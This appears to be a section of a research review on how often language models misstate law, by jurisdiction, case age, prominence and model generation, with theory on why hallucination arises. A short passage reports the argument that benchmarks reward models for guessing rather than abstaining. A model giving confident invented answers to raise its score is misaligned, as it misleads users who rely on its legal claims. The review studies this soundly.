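Curran and colleagues suggest that the models saw more text about the law of larger jurisdictions. To support this, they compare two statutes from the Sydney responses. The Fair Work Act 2009 is federal and covers employment across Australia. The models cited it 33 times and were wrong 39.4% of the time. The Residential Tenancies Act 2010 applies only in New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people. The models cited it 32 times and were wrong every time.

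The comparison is striking, but it mixes the level of government with the subject. Housing had the highest error rate in all three cities:

| Error rate | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The 32 tenancy responses also provide less evidence than 32 independent responses would. There were only 25 housing problems, each put to three models, so many of the responses must concern the same few provisions.

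The employment row supports the idea better. Employment is mostly governed by federal law in Australia, and Sydney did about as well as Los Angeles on it. On crime and traffic, where state law dominates, Sydney was 27 points behind. Family law doesn't fit so well. It is also mostly federal in Australia, but Sydney did no better than London on it. And the California codes that dominated the Los Angeles responses are state law, so being state law can't by itself make a statute hard.

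The population of a jurisdiction may play a part, but it does not explain the ranking alone. London did not come first, although the law that applies there covers at least all of England and Wales, with about 60 million people. California has about 39 million, nearly five times as many as New South Wales.

Another possible explanation is that a model may find the right law more easily when one code covers a whole subject. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, and the four most frequently cited laws made up 57%, 39% and 25% of the citations respectively. This would help to explain the Los Angeles result, but London should then have had the worst result, and Sydney did. The models also never described the Residential Tenancies Act correctly, although it is a single, comprehensive statute and so should have been easy to find.

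The test may favour the United States, and this explanation seems the hardest to rule out. Most users of r/legaladvice are American. Removing "DMV" from a post hides where it came from, but the problem is still one that an American thought worth posting. The models also come from American companies and were probably trained on a great deal of American legal writing. Any American city might therefore share Los Angeles's advantage. Adding a small American state to the test would help to separate the effect of nationality from that of population. If models answered more accurately about the law of Wyoming than about that of New South Wales, nationality would be a better explanation than population.

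### Japan, Colombia and Thailand

Single-country studies find many errors outside the United States, but they can't show that errors are more frequent there because none of them includes the same questions about American law.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered each question three times: with the question alone, with sample answers added, and with both sample answers and the text of relevant statutes added. Law professors gave the 189 answers an average score of 25.6 out of 100. A candidate who scores below 25 in the real exam fails outright.

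A law graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers. The graduate labeled 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents as false. These figures include both invented authorities and false descriptions of real ones, and they rest on one person's labels.

The gap between laws and precedents is 52 points, more than three times the gap between Los Angeles and Sydney, and it occurs within a single country. It may partly reflect that Japanese lawyers cite a judgment by its court and date, so a wrong date is enough to make the citation false. Still, a gap this large could distort comparisons between countries. If a test asked mostly about precedents in one country and mostly about laws in another, models would probably score much higher on the second, even if they knew both legal systems equally well.

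Error rates within Japanese law varied with the subject, from 14.8% of all mentions in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. They also varied with how much the model wrote. When given only the question, o3 mentioned about 32 authorities per answer, and 35% of the mentions were false, while GPT-4o mentioned about five, and 12% were false. A model can have a low rate of false citations simply because it cites very little. The professors scored o3 higher despite its higher error rate, at 29.8 against 16.2.

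A larger and more recent test covers Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search on 1,042 lawyer-reviewed questions. On 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 58% for Command R to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the written-answer questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1.

Three-quarters of the second score measures how closely the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, and the rest measures similarity of meaning. An answer can therefore lose points for leaving something out, so a score below half doesn't mean that fewer than half the answers were right. On a subset of 350 questions, an AI judge that the researchers had checked against lawyers rated only about half of the cited laws and rulings as correct. The others were the wrong authority or did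 not exist.

A few of the hardest multiple-choice questions were unfair to a model without search. Some depended on a document missing from the prompt, and one concerned a 2024 ruling issued after the models' training. But models that chose a wrong answer to a question chose the same one 87% of the time on average, so they seem to share particular misconceptions about Colombian law. They may be applying rules from a better-documented legal system, although Manrique and colleagues did not test for this.

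Little research covers the countries around Colombia. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found 41 legal language benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Six covered Latin America, all about Brazil. When that team asked five models 458 exam-style questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico, the best model got 79.7% right.

The Thai benchmark *NitiBench+* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much models fail to recall. Across models, supplying legal text with the question raised scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points on a 10-point scale. The benchmark takes its cases from three high courts and does not cover lower courts or other countries.

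### The same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, came closer to a proper comparison between countries. They wrote neutral sets of facts and asked what followed under the law of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may need a guardian's ratification in China or a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. The benchmark covers 55 such issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law.

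The simplest questions name one jurisdiction and offer a choice of answers. The test set holds a fifth of the 385 sets of facts, or 77, so one question is worth about 1.3 points:

| Model | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
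| Qwen3-14B | 94.8% | 90.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8% | 89.6% | 57.1% |

Fifteen of the 17 models did worst on German law. The gap is a question or two for the strongest models, but 20 points or more for many of the smaller ones. Germany has about twice as many people as California and a large body of published law, so this result doesn't fit the idea that models struggle with small jurisdictions.

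The model's origin may matter more here. Most of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which were built by Chinese companies, did better on Chinese law than on Californian law. The American model Llama did slightly better on Californian law. There are exceptions, such as the Chinese model GLM-4-9B, which also did slightly better on Californian law. If this pattern holds in larger tests, there may be no single ranking of jurisdictions by difficulty, because a model's accuracy on each one would depend partly on who trained it and on what text.

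The near-perfect scores should be read with some caution because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited matching sources. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions. This procedure removes many of the questions that strong models get wrong, and it may have removed more of them for one country than for another. DeepSeek's results are also puzzling, since DeepSeek-V3.2 helped select the questions, yet the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed more than a quarter of those on German law. The settings or the answer format may explain some of these errors.

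Models often cited the wrong sources even when they chose the right conclusion. On the single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 on a citation measure that penalises both wrong and missing sources.

In a harder task, the models had to match each of three jurisdictions to a conclusion from a pool. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly 87% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise the right rules and still attach them to the wrong country. That may be so, but GPT-5.6's errors could also reflect trouble with the answer format. It placed each country correctly about half the time. If its errors were independent, it would have got all three right on only about 11% of the questions, so it seems to have got most questions either entirely right or entirely wrong.

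### When the question names no place

All the tests so far told the model whose law to apply. People who ask about a deposit or a dismissal often don't name a jurisdiction, so the model has to guess. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that the guess depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible.

The language of a question often doesn't identify the jurisdiction. A question in Spanish could come from any of eighteen Latin American countries with their own civil-law systems. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested multilingual models on questions that didn't specify a country and found that they tended to fall back on American facts. The tendency was strongest for questions about language and about states and countries, including their government, which scored about 0.23 to 0.30 on the study's index, compared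 with 0.07 for leisure and culture. The models very rarely mentioned that they were comparing a local fact with an American one, so a user would usually have no sign that the answer was about the wrong country.

A model can answer correctly even when it wrongly assumes which country's law applies. One test question, written in Indonesian, asked for the legal drinking age. Indonesia has the same limit as the United States, so a model could get the question right without considering Indonesian law.

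The *Place Matters* rates don't include this kind of error, because every prompt in the study named the city. Defaulting to American law will often do no harm to a user in Los Angeles, but it gives a user in Sydney the law of another country. In everyday use, the gap between the two cities may therefore be wider than the 16 points the study measured.

### American states

No known study ranks the American states by how often models misstate their law. *Place Matters* covers one state, and the results of Dahl and colleagues concern federal courts located in each state rather than the states' own courts. The claim that models know California's law better than Wyoming's is plausible but untested.

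*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) covers unemployment law in all 50 states, though it tests research tools that search the statutes. The best tool scored 83% against the U.S. Department of Labor's reference answers. The researchers checked the provisions that the tool seemed to have cited wrongly and found that many were valid ones the Department had missed. Correcting for this raised the score to 92%.

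A nine-point correction would matter a great deal in a ranking of states. If the official answers were less complete for some states than for others, a tool would seem to do worse in those states even if it were equally accurate everywhere.

European comparisons have a similar weakness. Court level affects scores in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, and the mix of court levels in the samples varies by country. A lower score for one country might therefore reflect the courts in its sample rather than how well models handle its law. The same task name can also refer to different legal tasks in different countries.

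### Why court filings cannot rank jurisdictions

The best-known figures on legal hallucination by place come from courtrooms. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false material generated by AI. It shows that the problem reaches real courts in many countries. Counts from it are tempting to read as a ranking of where models make the most errors, but a recorded case depends on much more than the model:

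recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a false citation left in × share detected × share published

Only the third factor depends on the model's accuracy, and even that one also depends on how carefully people check their work. Suppose that two states each have 100,000 filings, with these invented figures:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 20% | 10% |
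| AI-written filings with a false citation | 5% | 10% |
| False citations detected | 50% | 25% |
| Detected cases that reach a published decision | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 400 | 100 |

AI-written filings contain false citations twice as often in State B, but State A has four times as many recorded cases.

Each of these factors probably differs between real places. Lawyers and litigants in one country may use AI more than those in another. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up every citation, so detection of false citations is probably less reliable when neither side has a lawyer. Many trial courts issue no written decision that outsiders could find, and some judges deal with false citations orally. American courts account for most of the database's entries, even though the American city had the lowest error rate in *Place Matters*.

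Rankings of U.S. states are also unclear. Two press reports on the same commercial study of the database disagree about which state has the most cases, with one naming North Dakota and the other California. North Dakota has fewer than 800,000 people, so it would be surprising if it had the highest raw count.

A misread abbreviation might explain North Dakota's high ranking. Lawyers write "N.D. Cal." for the federal court of the Northern District of California and "N.D. Ill." for that of the Northern District of Illinois, but "N.D." alone means North Dakota. A person or program that read only the first part of the court's name would credit North Dakota with cases from every Northern District in the country. Misreading "S.D.", for Southern District, would likewise credit South Dakota with cases from every Southern District. This is conjecture, and a ranking per head of population could also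 put a small state first. One check would be South Dakota's position in the study, since the Southern District of New York is among the busiest federal courts and the same mistake should have pushed South Dakota near the top as well.

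## Case age and prominence, and why rarely mentioned law is recalled worse

Dahl and colleagues found that language models hallucinated most on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. The common summary that models do worse on older cases therefore oversimplifies the evidence.

The study's introduction may have encouraged the simpler version. There, Dahl and colleagues write that models perform better on newer cases, and they report the rise in errors on the most recent cases only in the results. Those results cover only the Supreme Court and appear in a graph without a table of rates, so the shape of the curve is clearer than the size of the changes in error rates.

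### An old famous case and a recent obscure one

The age of a case correlates with several other factors that could affect accuracy. Two Supreme Court cases help separate them. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Court established its power to strike down unconstitutional statutes. In *Coleman v. Tollefson* (2015), it settled when a prisoner with several failed lawsuits must pay the court's fee in advance. Nearly every American law student reads *Marbury*, but few read *Coleman*.

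| Possible cause of error | *Marbury* (1803) | *Coleman* (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Old-fashioned language | Harder | Easier |
| Low prominence | Easier | Harder |
| Decision later than the model's training text | No effect | No effect on the four models tested |
| Poor digital copy | Harder, if the model depends on scans | Easier |

Models probably recall *Marbury v. Madison* better than obscure newer cases, which would mean that prominence can outweigh age. Many textbooks describe the case in modern English, so a model could learn about it without being trained on the original opinion.

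The models probably do poorly on the newest cases in the sample because recent decisions have had less time to attract citations and commentary. Training cutoffs don't explain the poor results, since the sample stops in 2015 and all four models were trained on text written years later. Dahl and colleagues conclude that a model's best knowledge may lag several years behind current law.

Digitisation could matter more for the oldest cases, because scanning software misreads old print more often than new. Every case in the sample has a digital copy, since the researchers used digital collections such as the Caselaw Access Project, for which Harvard's law library scanned printed volumes of American decisions. Early cases also have two citation forms. Lawyers can cite *Marbury* as 5 U.S. 137 or as 1 Cranch 137, after William Cranch, who compiled the volume. A program that compares citations could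 reject an answer in the older form, although a lawyer would accept it.

The Court's history is another reason older cases tend to be less prominent. Until 1925 it had to hear many routine appeals, and since then it has chosen most of its cases. A random case from the 1880s is therefore more likely to be a minor commercial or land dispute than one from the 1960s is. The Warren Court also decided unusually many cases that the public still discusses, including *Brown v. Board of Education* on school segregation and *Miranda v. Arizona* on police questioning.

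When Dahl and colleagues asked models who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often and PaLM 2 favoured Justice John McLean. Both men sat on the Court in the nineteenth century, so these biases would produce some correct answers by chance on old cases and more errors on modern ones. They may therefore hide part of the difficulty with old cases.

The age pattern could largely reflect differences in prominence. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare cases of different ages that later courts cite about equally. Dahl and colleagues graphed age and prominence separately, which doesn't allow that comparison, but they released their questions and the models' answers, so someone could make it without rerunning the experiment.

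### Prominence in the citation network

To measure prominence, Dahl and colleagues used PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Applied to law, it gives a case a high score if many other cases cite it, and more so if those cases have high scores themselves. In its standard form, the score of case *i* is

score(*i*) = (1 − *d*) / *N* + *d* × Σ score(*j*) / *L*(*j*)

The sum runs over every case *j* that cites case *i*. *L*(*j*) is the number of cases that *j* cites, *N* is the number of cases in the network, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose a landmark decision has a score of 0.01, a minor one has a score of 0.0001, and each cites 20 cases. One citation from the landmark then adds as much to a case's score as 100 citations from minor decisions like this one.

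The Caselaw Access Project converts these scores into percentiles. Dahl and colleagues compared the percentiles with hallucination rates on Supreme Court cases and found that errors fell as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but not Llama 2, errors fell much more steeply at around the 90th percentile. The researchers took this steeper fall as a sign that models favour the best-known decisions even among Supreme Court cases.

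The sharp bend may come partly from the percentile scale, though. Citations are very unequal, so a step of nine percentiles near the top covers a far larger difference in prominence than the same step in the middle. Suppose there are 5,000 cases and a case's prominence score is inversely proportional to its rank. Moving from the 50th to the 59th percentile takes a case from rank 2,500 to 2,050 and raises its score by 22%. Moving from the 90th to the 99th takes it from rank 500 to 50 and multiplies its score by ten. Even if accuracy improved smoothly with prominence, the graph would bend sharply near the top. The result is good evidence that models recall prominent cases better, but weaker evidence that a case must pass a threshold of prominence before models recall it.

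The number of cases beyond the bend could also depend on which decisions the percentiles cover. If they rank each case against all American decisions rather than only Supreme Court decisions, far more than a tenth of the Supreme Court's cases would fall in the top tenth.

PageRank measures a case's prominence among courts, which can differ greatly from its prominence elsewhere. Courts cite *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986) constantly because it governs requests to decide a case without a trial, but few people outside the profession have heard of it. *Bush v. Gore* (2000) decided a presidential election and is the subject of many books, but courts cite it far less often, partly because the Court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that dispute. If models answered more accurately about *Celotex* than about *Bush v. Gore*, that would suggest they learn case law mainly from judicial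 opinions, while the opposite result would suggest they learn it mainly from news, books and websites.

A case's PageRank score also depends on its age. Decisions can cite only earlier ones, so a new decision starts with a score near zero, which rises as later courts cite it. The newest cases in a sample therefore tend to have low prominence, even if they later become important. This fits the rise in errors for the most recent cases in the age graph.

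### Overruled cases

Answers about older cases can also be wrong because an old decision may no longer be the law. Dahl and colleagues gave the models 279 Supreme Court decisions that the Court had later overruled and asked what year each was overruled. They asked the same question about 1,000 decisions that had never been overruled, and a model passed if it did not supply a year.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
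|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the year, with examples in the prompt | 72.5% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| Wrong about the year, without examples | 81.0% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 97.2% |
| Accepted that a valid case had been overruled, without examples | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100% | 2.7% |

The year task is strict because an answer that is off by one year counts as wrong. Lawyers also care more about whether a case is still good law than about exactly when it was overruled. The last row is more relevant to that question. GPT-4 accepted the false premise that a case had been overruled for more than half of the valid decisions, so an overruling date from it was poor evidence that the case had been overruled. Llama 2's low figure is probably weak evidence of what it knew, because it rejected the premises of most questions, whether true or false.

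A newer study gives models the relevant text and tests whether they can read it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from an official list of overruled decisions. In each pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them.

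Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. These are the results of the three strongest models by the date of the overruling decision:

| | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 25% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models are sensitive to the era of a case. The evidence is strong for GPT-5, because the 28-point gap between the middle and modern periods is about four times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its scores differ by only ten points across the three periods and the earliest period has just 17 pairs. The other two models, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were right less than 3% of the time in every period, which is too low to show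 a pattern.

The answer was in the text, so GPT-5's errors on old cases can't simply be failures to remember them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with archaic terms, unfamiliar citation styles and different ways of arguing. If so, a case's age can have its own effect, at least on how well the model reads it. The study doesn't show whether cases keep getting easier the more recent they are, because its modern period runs from the Warren Court to 2025 and the average might not show a decline on the latest decisions.

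Some other results suggest a problem with the test format. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, which should be an easier question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73% to 42%. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but it wrongly denied the overruling in 55 cases. When the researchers reversed the cases and asked whether the older one had overruled the newer, both models correctly answered no every time. That question can be answered from the dates alone, so the perfect scores are not evidence of legal understanding.

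### How often the training text mentions a fact

The usual explanation for errors on obscure law is that the training text rarely mentions it. The best-known evidence comes from outside law. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compares models' accuracy on general-knowledge questions with the number of training documents that mention the entities (people, places or things) in both the question and its answer. If the question were who wrote *Marbury*, the count would include documents that mention both the case and Chief Justice John Marshall.

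Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The pattern held across several sets of questions, training collections and model sizes, up to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). The researchers report that the relationship is causal as well as a correlation, which matters because well-known facts might also be easier for other reasons, such as having simpler answers. In 2022, they extrapolated from the models then available and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts. That estimate describes the models of that time better than it predicts how current ones perform.

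This explanation fits much of the legal evidence. Supreme Court cases probably appear in far more documents than appeals-court cases, prominent cases in more than obscure ones, and decisions from the 1960s in more than decisions from the past few years. The D.C. Circuit is an exception, because the models did worst there despite its influence.

Some older results also suggest that models recall less frequently mentioned facts worse. Courts usually cite a case without naming the judge who wrote the opinion, so the training text probably repeats a case's citation more often than its author. GPT-3.5 gave the right citation for 36% of Supreme Court cases but the right author for at most 17%, even though it is far easier to guess one of nine justices than the correct volume and page. PaLM 2 also did slightly better on citations. GPT-4 and Llama 2, however, did better on authors than on citations,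 so this is at most a hint.

This evidence is all indirect. Dahl and colleagues did not count how often each case appeared in the training text, and neither did Curran and colleagues, who offered the same explanation for the models' errors on a Sydney tenancy statute. They inferred frequency from a court's rank, a case's citations or a jurisdiction's size, each of which could affect accuracy in some other way. For example, prominent cases tend to have clear holdings that other writers have already summarised.

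Testing directly whether models recall rarely mentioned cases worse would require a model whose training text is open to researchers, which rules out most commercial models. Researchers could search that text for each case's citation, since many cases share a name, and compare the number of mentions with the model's accuracy on that case. The most informative cases would be those from high courts that are rarely mentioned and those from lower courts that are mentioned often. If accuracy followed the number of mentions, court rank would matter mainly because more is written about higher courts' cases.

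### Facts that appear only once

Theory can show why rare facts might cause errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum hallucination rate for a model in a simplified world. Their main assumptions are these:

- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule allows a model to work out one it hasn't seen. The page on which a case begins is arbitrary. Whether an Ohio district court must follow the Sixth Circuit isn't, because a general rule gives the answer.
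- Every training document is true, contains at most one such fact, and is an independent random draw from an unchanging body of text.
- Plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text.
- The model writes freely, without a user's question.

In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability, such as one in a million, have that same average probability of appearing in real text. This kind of calibration doesn't measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions.

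The argument has three steps. First, some true facts are missing from the training text, and their share of future text can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, about 20% of her future sightings will probably be of species not yet on her list.

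Second, unseen statements must make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output as unseen facts do of real text. Third, nearly all unseen statements are false and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so most of the unseen statements it generates must be false.

With at least 99% probability, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / false statements) − 7 / √*n*

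Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and chance in the sample. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than *M*, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under these assumptions. That model is useless for writing because it only repeats facts from its training text and adds random unseen statements at the required rate.

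### An example with 10,000 case facts

Suppose that a training text contains 10,000 statements of case citations, and that 2,000 of them give a citation that appears nowhere else in the text. Then *M* is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. Suppose also that each true citation has 500,000 plausible false alternatives, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The minimum is

0.20 − 0 − 300 / 500,000 − 7 / √10,000 = 0.20 − 0.0006 − 0.07 ≈ 0.13

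When this model produces citations, at least 13% of them will be false.

The 10,000 must be statements, including repetitions. If the text instead contained 10,000 different facts, with 2,000 appearing once and 8,000 appearing ten times each, it would contain 82,000 statements. *M* would then be only 2.4%, and the correction for chance would cancel it, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The model may correctly recall all 2,000 facts that appeared only once in its training text. Their number matters because it indicates how many other facts the text left out, and the errors come from the model's answers about those missing facts.

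The minimum depends heavily on the number of plausible wrong answers. If each fact were the name of the judge who wrote an opinion, and each had only 100 plausible wrong answers, the third term would be 300 / 100, or 3. Subtracting it would make the minimum negative, which gives no information about the model.

The equal-chance assumption also doesn't hold exactly, because a model that has seen a case's true citation could rule out every other citation for that case, which makes the remaining statements unequally likely. Kalai and Vempala allow for moderate departures from the assumption by multiplying the third term by a factor *r*. In this example, even *r* = 10 raises the term to only 0.006.

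A weaker version of the theorem drops the assumption that unseen facts have the same expected frequency, but its third term grows with the number of documents. Here that term would be 300 × 10,000 / 500,000, or 6, and the minimum would vanish. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, notes that this version gives no guarantee once the training text is large enough, and derives new minimums to complement it. The model may still hallucinate without that guarantee, but this proof no longer shows that it must.

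### Adding questions and "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to cover users' questions and models that can decline to answer. It starts from a task easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements are true ones from real text, and half are random errors. A model that can't tell them apart will also produce errors when it writes.

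If the missing facts from the example make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the test, because only half of the test is real text. A model that rejects everything it hasn't seen will misjudge that 10%. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, so its minimum error rate in writing is about 20%.

For arbitrary facts, the full result, which again holds with at least 99% probability, is

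error rate ≥ *S* − 2 / *W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − miscalibration

*N* is the number of training examples, each made up of a question and a response. *S* is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer, and *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The correction for chance is much larger than in the earlier theorem. With 10,000 examples it is 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing when *S* is 20%. The guarantee becomes useful only with much more text:

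| Training examples | Seen once | 2023 minimum | 2025 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 12.9% | None |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 19.2% | 8.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 19.9% | 18.5% |

The table assumes perfect calibration and 500,000 wrong answers per question, as before. The newer theorem works better with short lists of answers. With 100 possible wrong authors, the second term is only 0.02. With eight, the number for a Supreme Court opinion whose year is known, it is 0.25, which again eliminates the guarantee. A model choosing among nine justices will often be right by luck.

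Neither theorem shows that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of cases and declines every other question. The theorems subtract miscalibration from the minimum error rate, and both of these systems are miscalibrated because they decline far more often than ordinary text does. In the example, suppose that a model answers the 80% of questions it has seen and abstains on the other 20%. If the real text would answer those unseen questions, the model's output differs from it by 20 percentage points. Miscalibration is therefore 0.20, and subtracting it from 0.20 brings the minimum error rate to zero.

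The theorems therefore apply most directly to a model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to imitate text. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in post-training, where they could teach it to abstain when it lacks an answer.

### Why models still guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because the tests that developers care about reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of giving the right citation can expect 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains, and guessing is the better strategy whenever the chance is above zero. The researchers reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

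"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 10% chance of being right would expect 0.1 − (0.9 × 9) = −8 points from guessing, and should abstain. A model with a 95% chance would expect 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points, and should answer. A lawyer might find that penalty too small for a false citation in a court filing, but a test could set a higher threshold.

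Together with the frequency explanation, this would account for many errors on obscure law. The model lacks the fact because the training text rarely or never mentions it, and it guesses because it has been rewarded for guessing. If models abstained whenever they lacked the fact, obscure cases would produce more abstentions but few extra errors.

The proof that guessing maximises the score is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark grading. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. Models also differ in how often they guess, even though their developers presumably judged them by similar benchmarks. When asked for citations for district-court cases, GPT-4 usually declined, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 almost always guessed.

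### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theorems may not explain invented citations, the most notorious legal hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear more than once in a large training text. They find no statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about such facts, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model may not retain everything in its training text.

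The same objection applies to many published cases. A Supreme Court decision appears in its own text, in later opinions, in textbooks and on several websites, so it should rarely be a fact seen only once in training. GPT-4 still got most Supreme Court citations wrong. A district-court ruling that nobody has cited is more likely to be seen only once, and developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which could leave a single copy of it. Without counts from the training text, nobody can say how many cases appear only once.

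The theoretical minimum and the error rates from legal studies also weight facts differently. The theorems weight each fact by how often it appears in text, so famous cases dominate the average. Dahl and colleagues drew cases at random, which gave an obscure ruling the same weight as a landmark. In the example with 82,000 statements, facts that appear only once make up 2.4% of the statements but 20% of the distinct facts. A test that samples facts evenly would therefore include these rare facts about eight times as often as one that samples statements, and its error rate could be much higher than the theorem's minimum without contradicting it.

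The theorems also assume a world that doesn't change, but the law changes. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Courts and scholars cited the case as a foundation of administrative law for 40 years, until the Court overruled it in 2024. A model trained shortly afterwards would have been trained on far more text that treats *Chevron* as good law than text that reports its overruling. It would probably give the case's name, citation and holding correctly. But the case's fame could make the model more likely to give the outdated answer that courts may still rely on it.

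## Newer models and models that can search: does the pattern persist?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answered from memory, many of them from 2023 or 2024. People now use newer models, often with web search, and lawyers can buy research tools that search legal databases. Newer models invent far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 did, and search usually reduces errors further. But no known study has compared court levels in a system that searches, so there is only indirect evidence on whether the remaining errors cluster in obscure law.

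### False citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues tested eight models that were each the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025: two releases of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They collected court filings that contained false citations from AI, inferred prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees, and included details of her finances.

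The models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document. Liu and colleagues looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The rates for the other later models appear only on a graph. The researchers conclude that error rates no longer fall consistently from one model to the next.

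Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier release exaggerates the rise somewhat, but a fivefold difference is too large for that to explain all of it. The rise may not extend to other uses. Every prompt came from a filing in which AI had already made errors, so the prompts may be harder than ordinary drafting. The models were also free defaults rather than the strongest available, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models. The models probably also answered without searching, because the dated version names suggest that the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface, where a model searches only if the user turns search on.

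Even a low error rate per citation can leave many documents with at least one false citation. If errors were independent, 12% of documents with ten citations would contain one at an error rate of 1.23%, and 49% would at 6.57%. Both figures would be lower if errors cluster in certain documents, as they probably do, but newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises the chance of an error.

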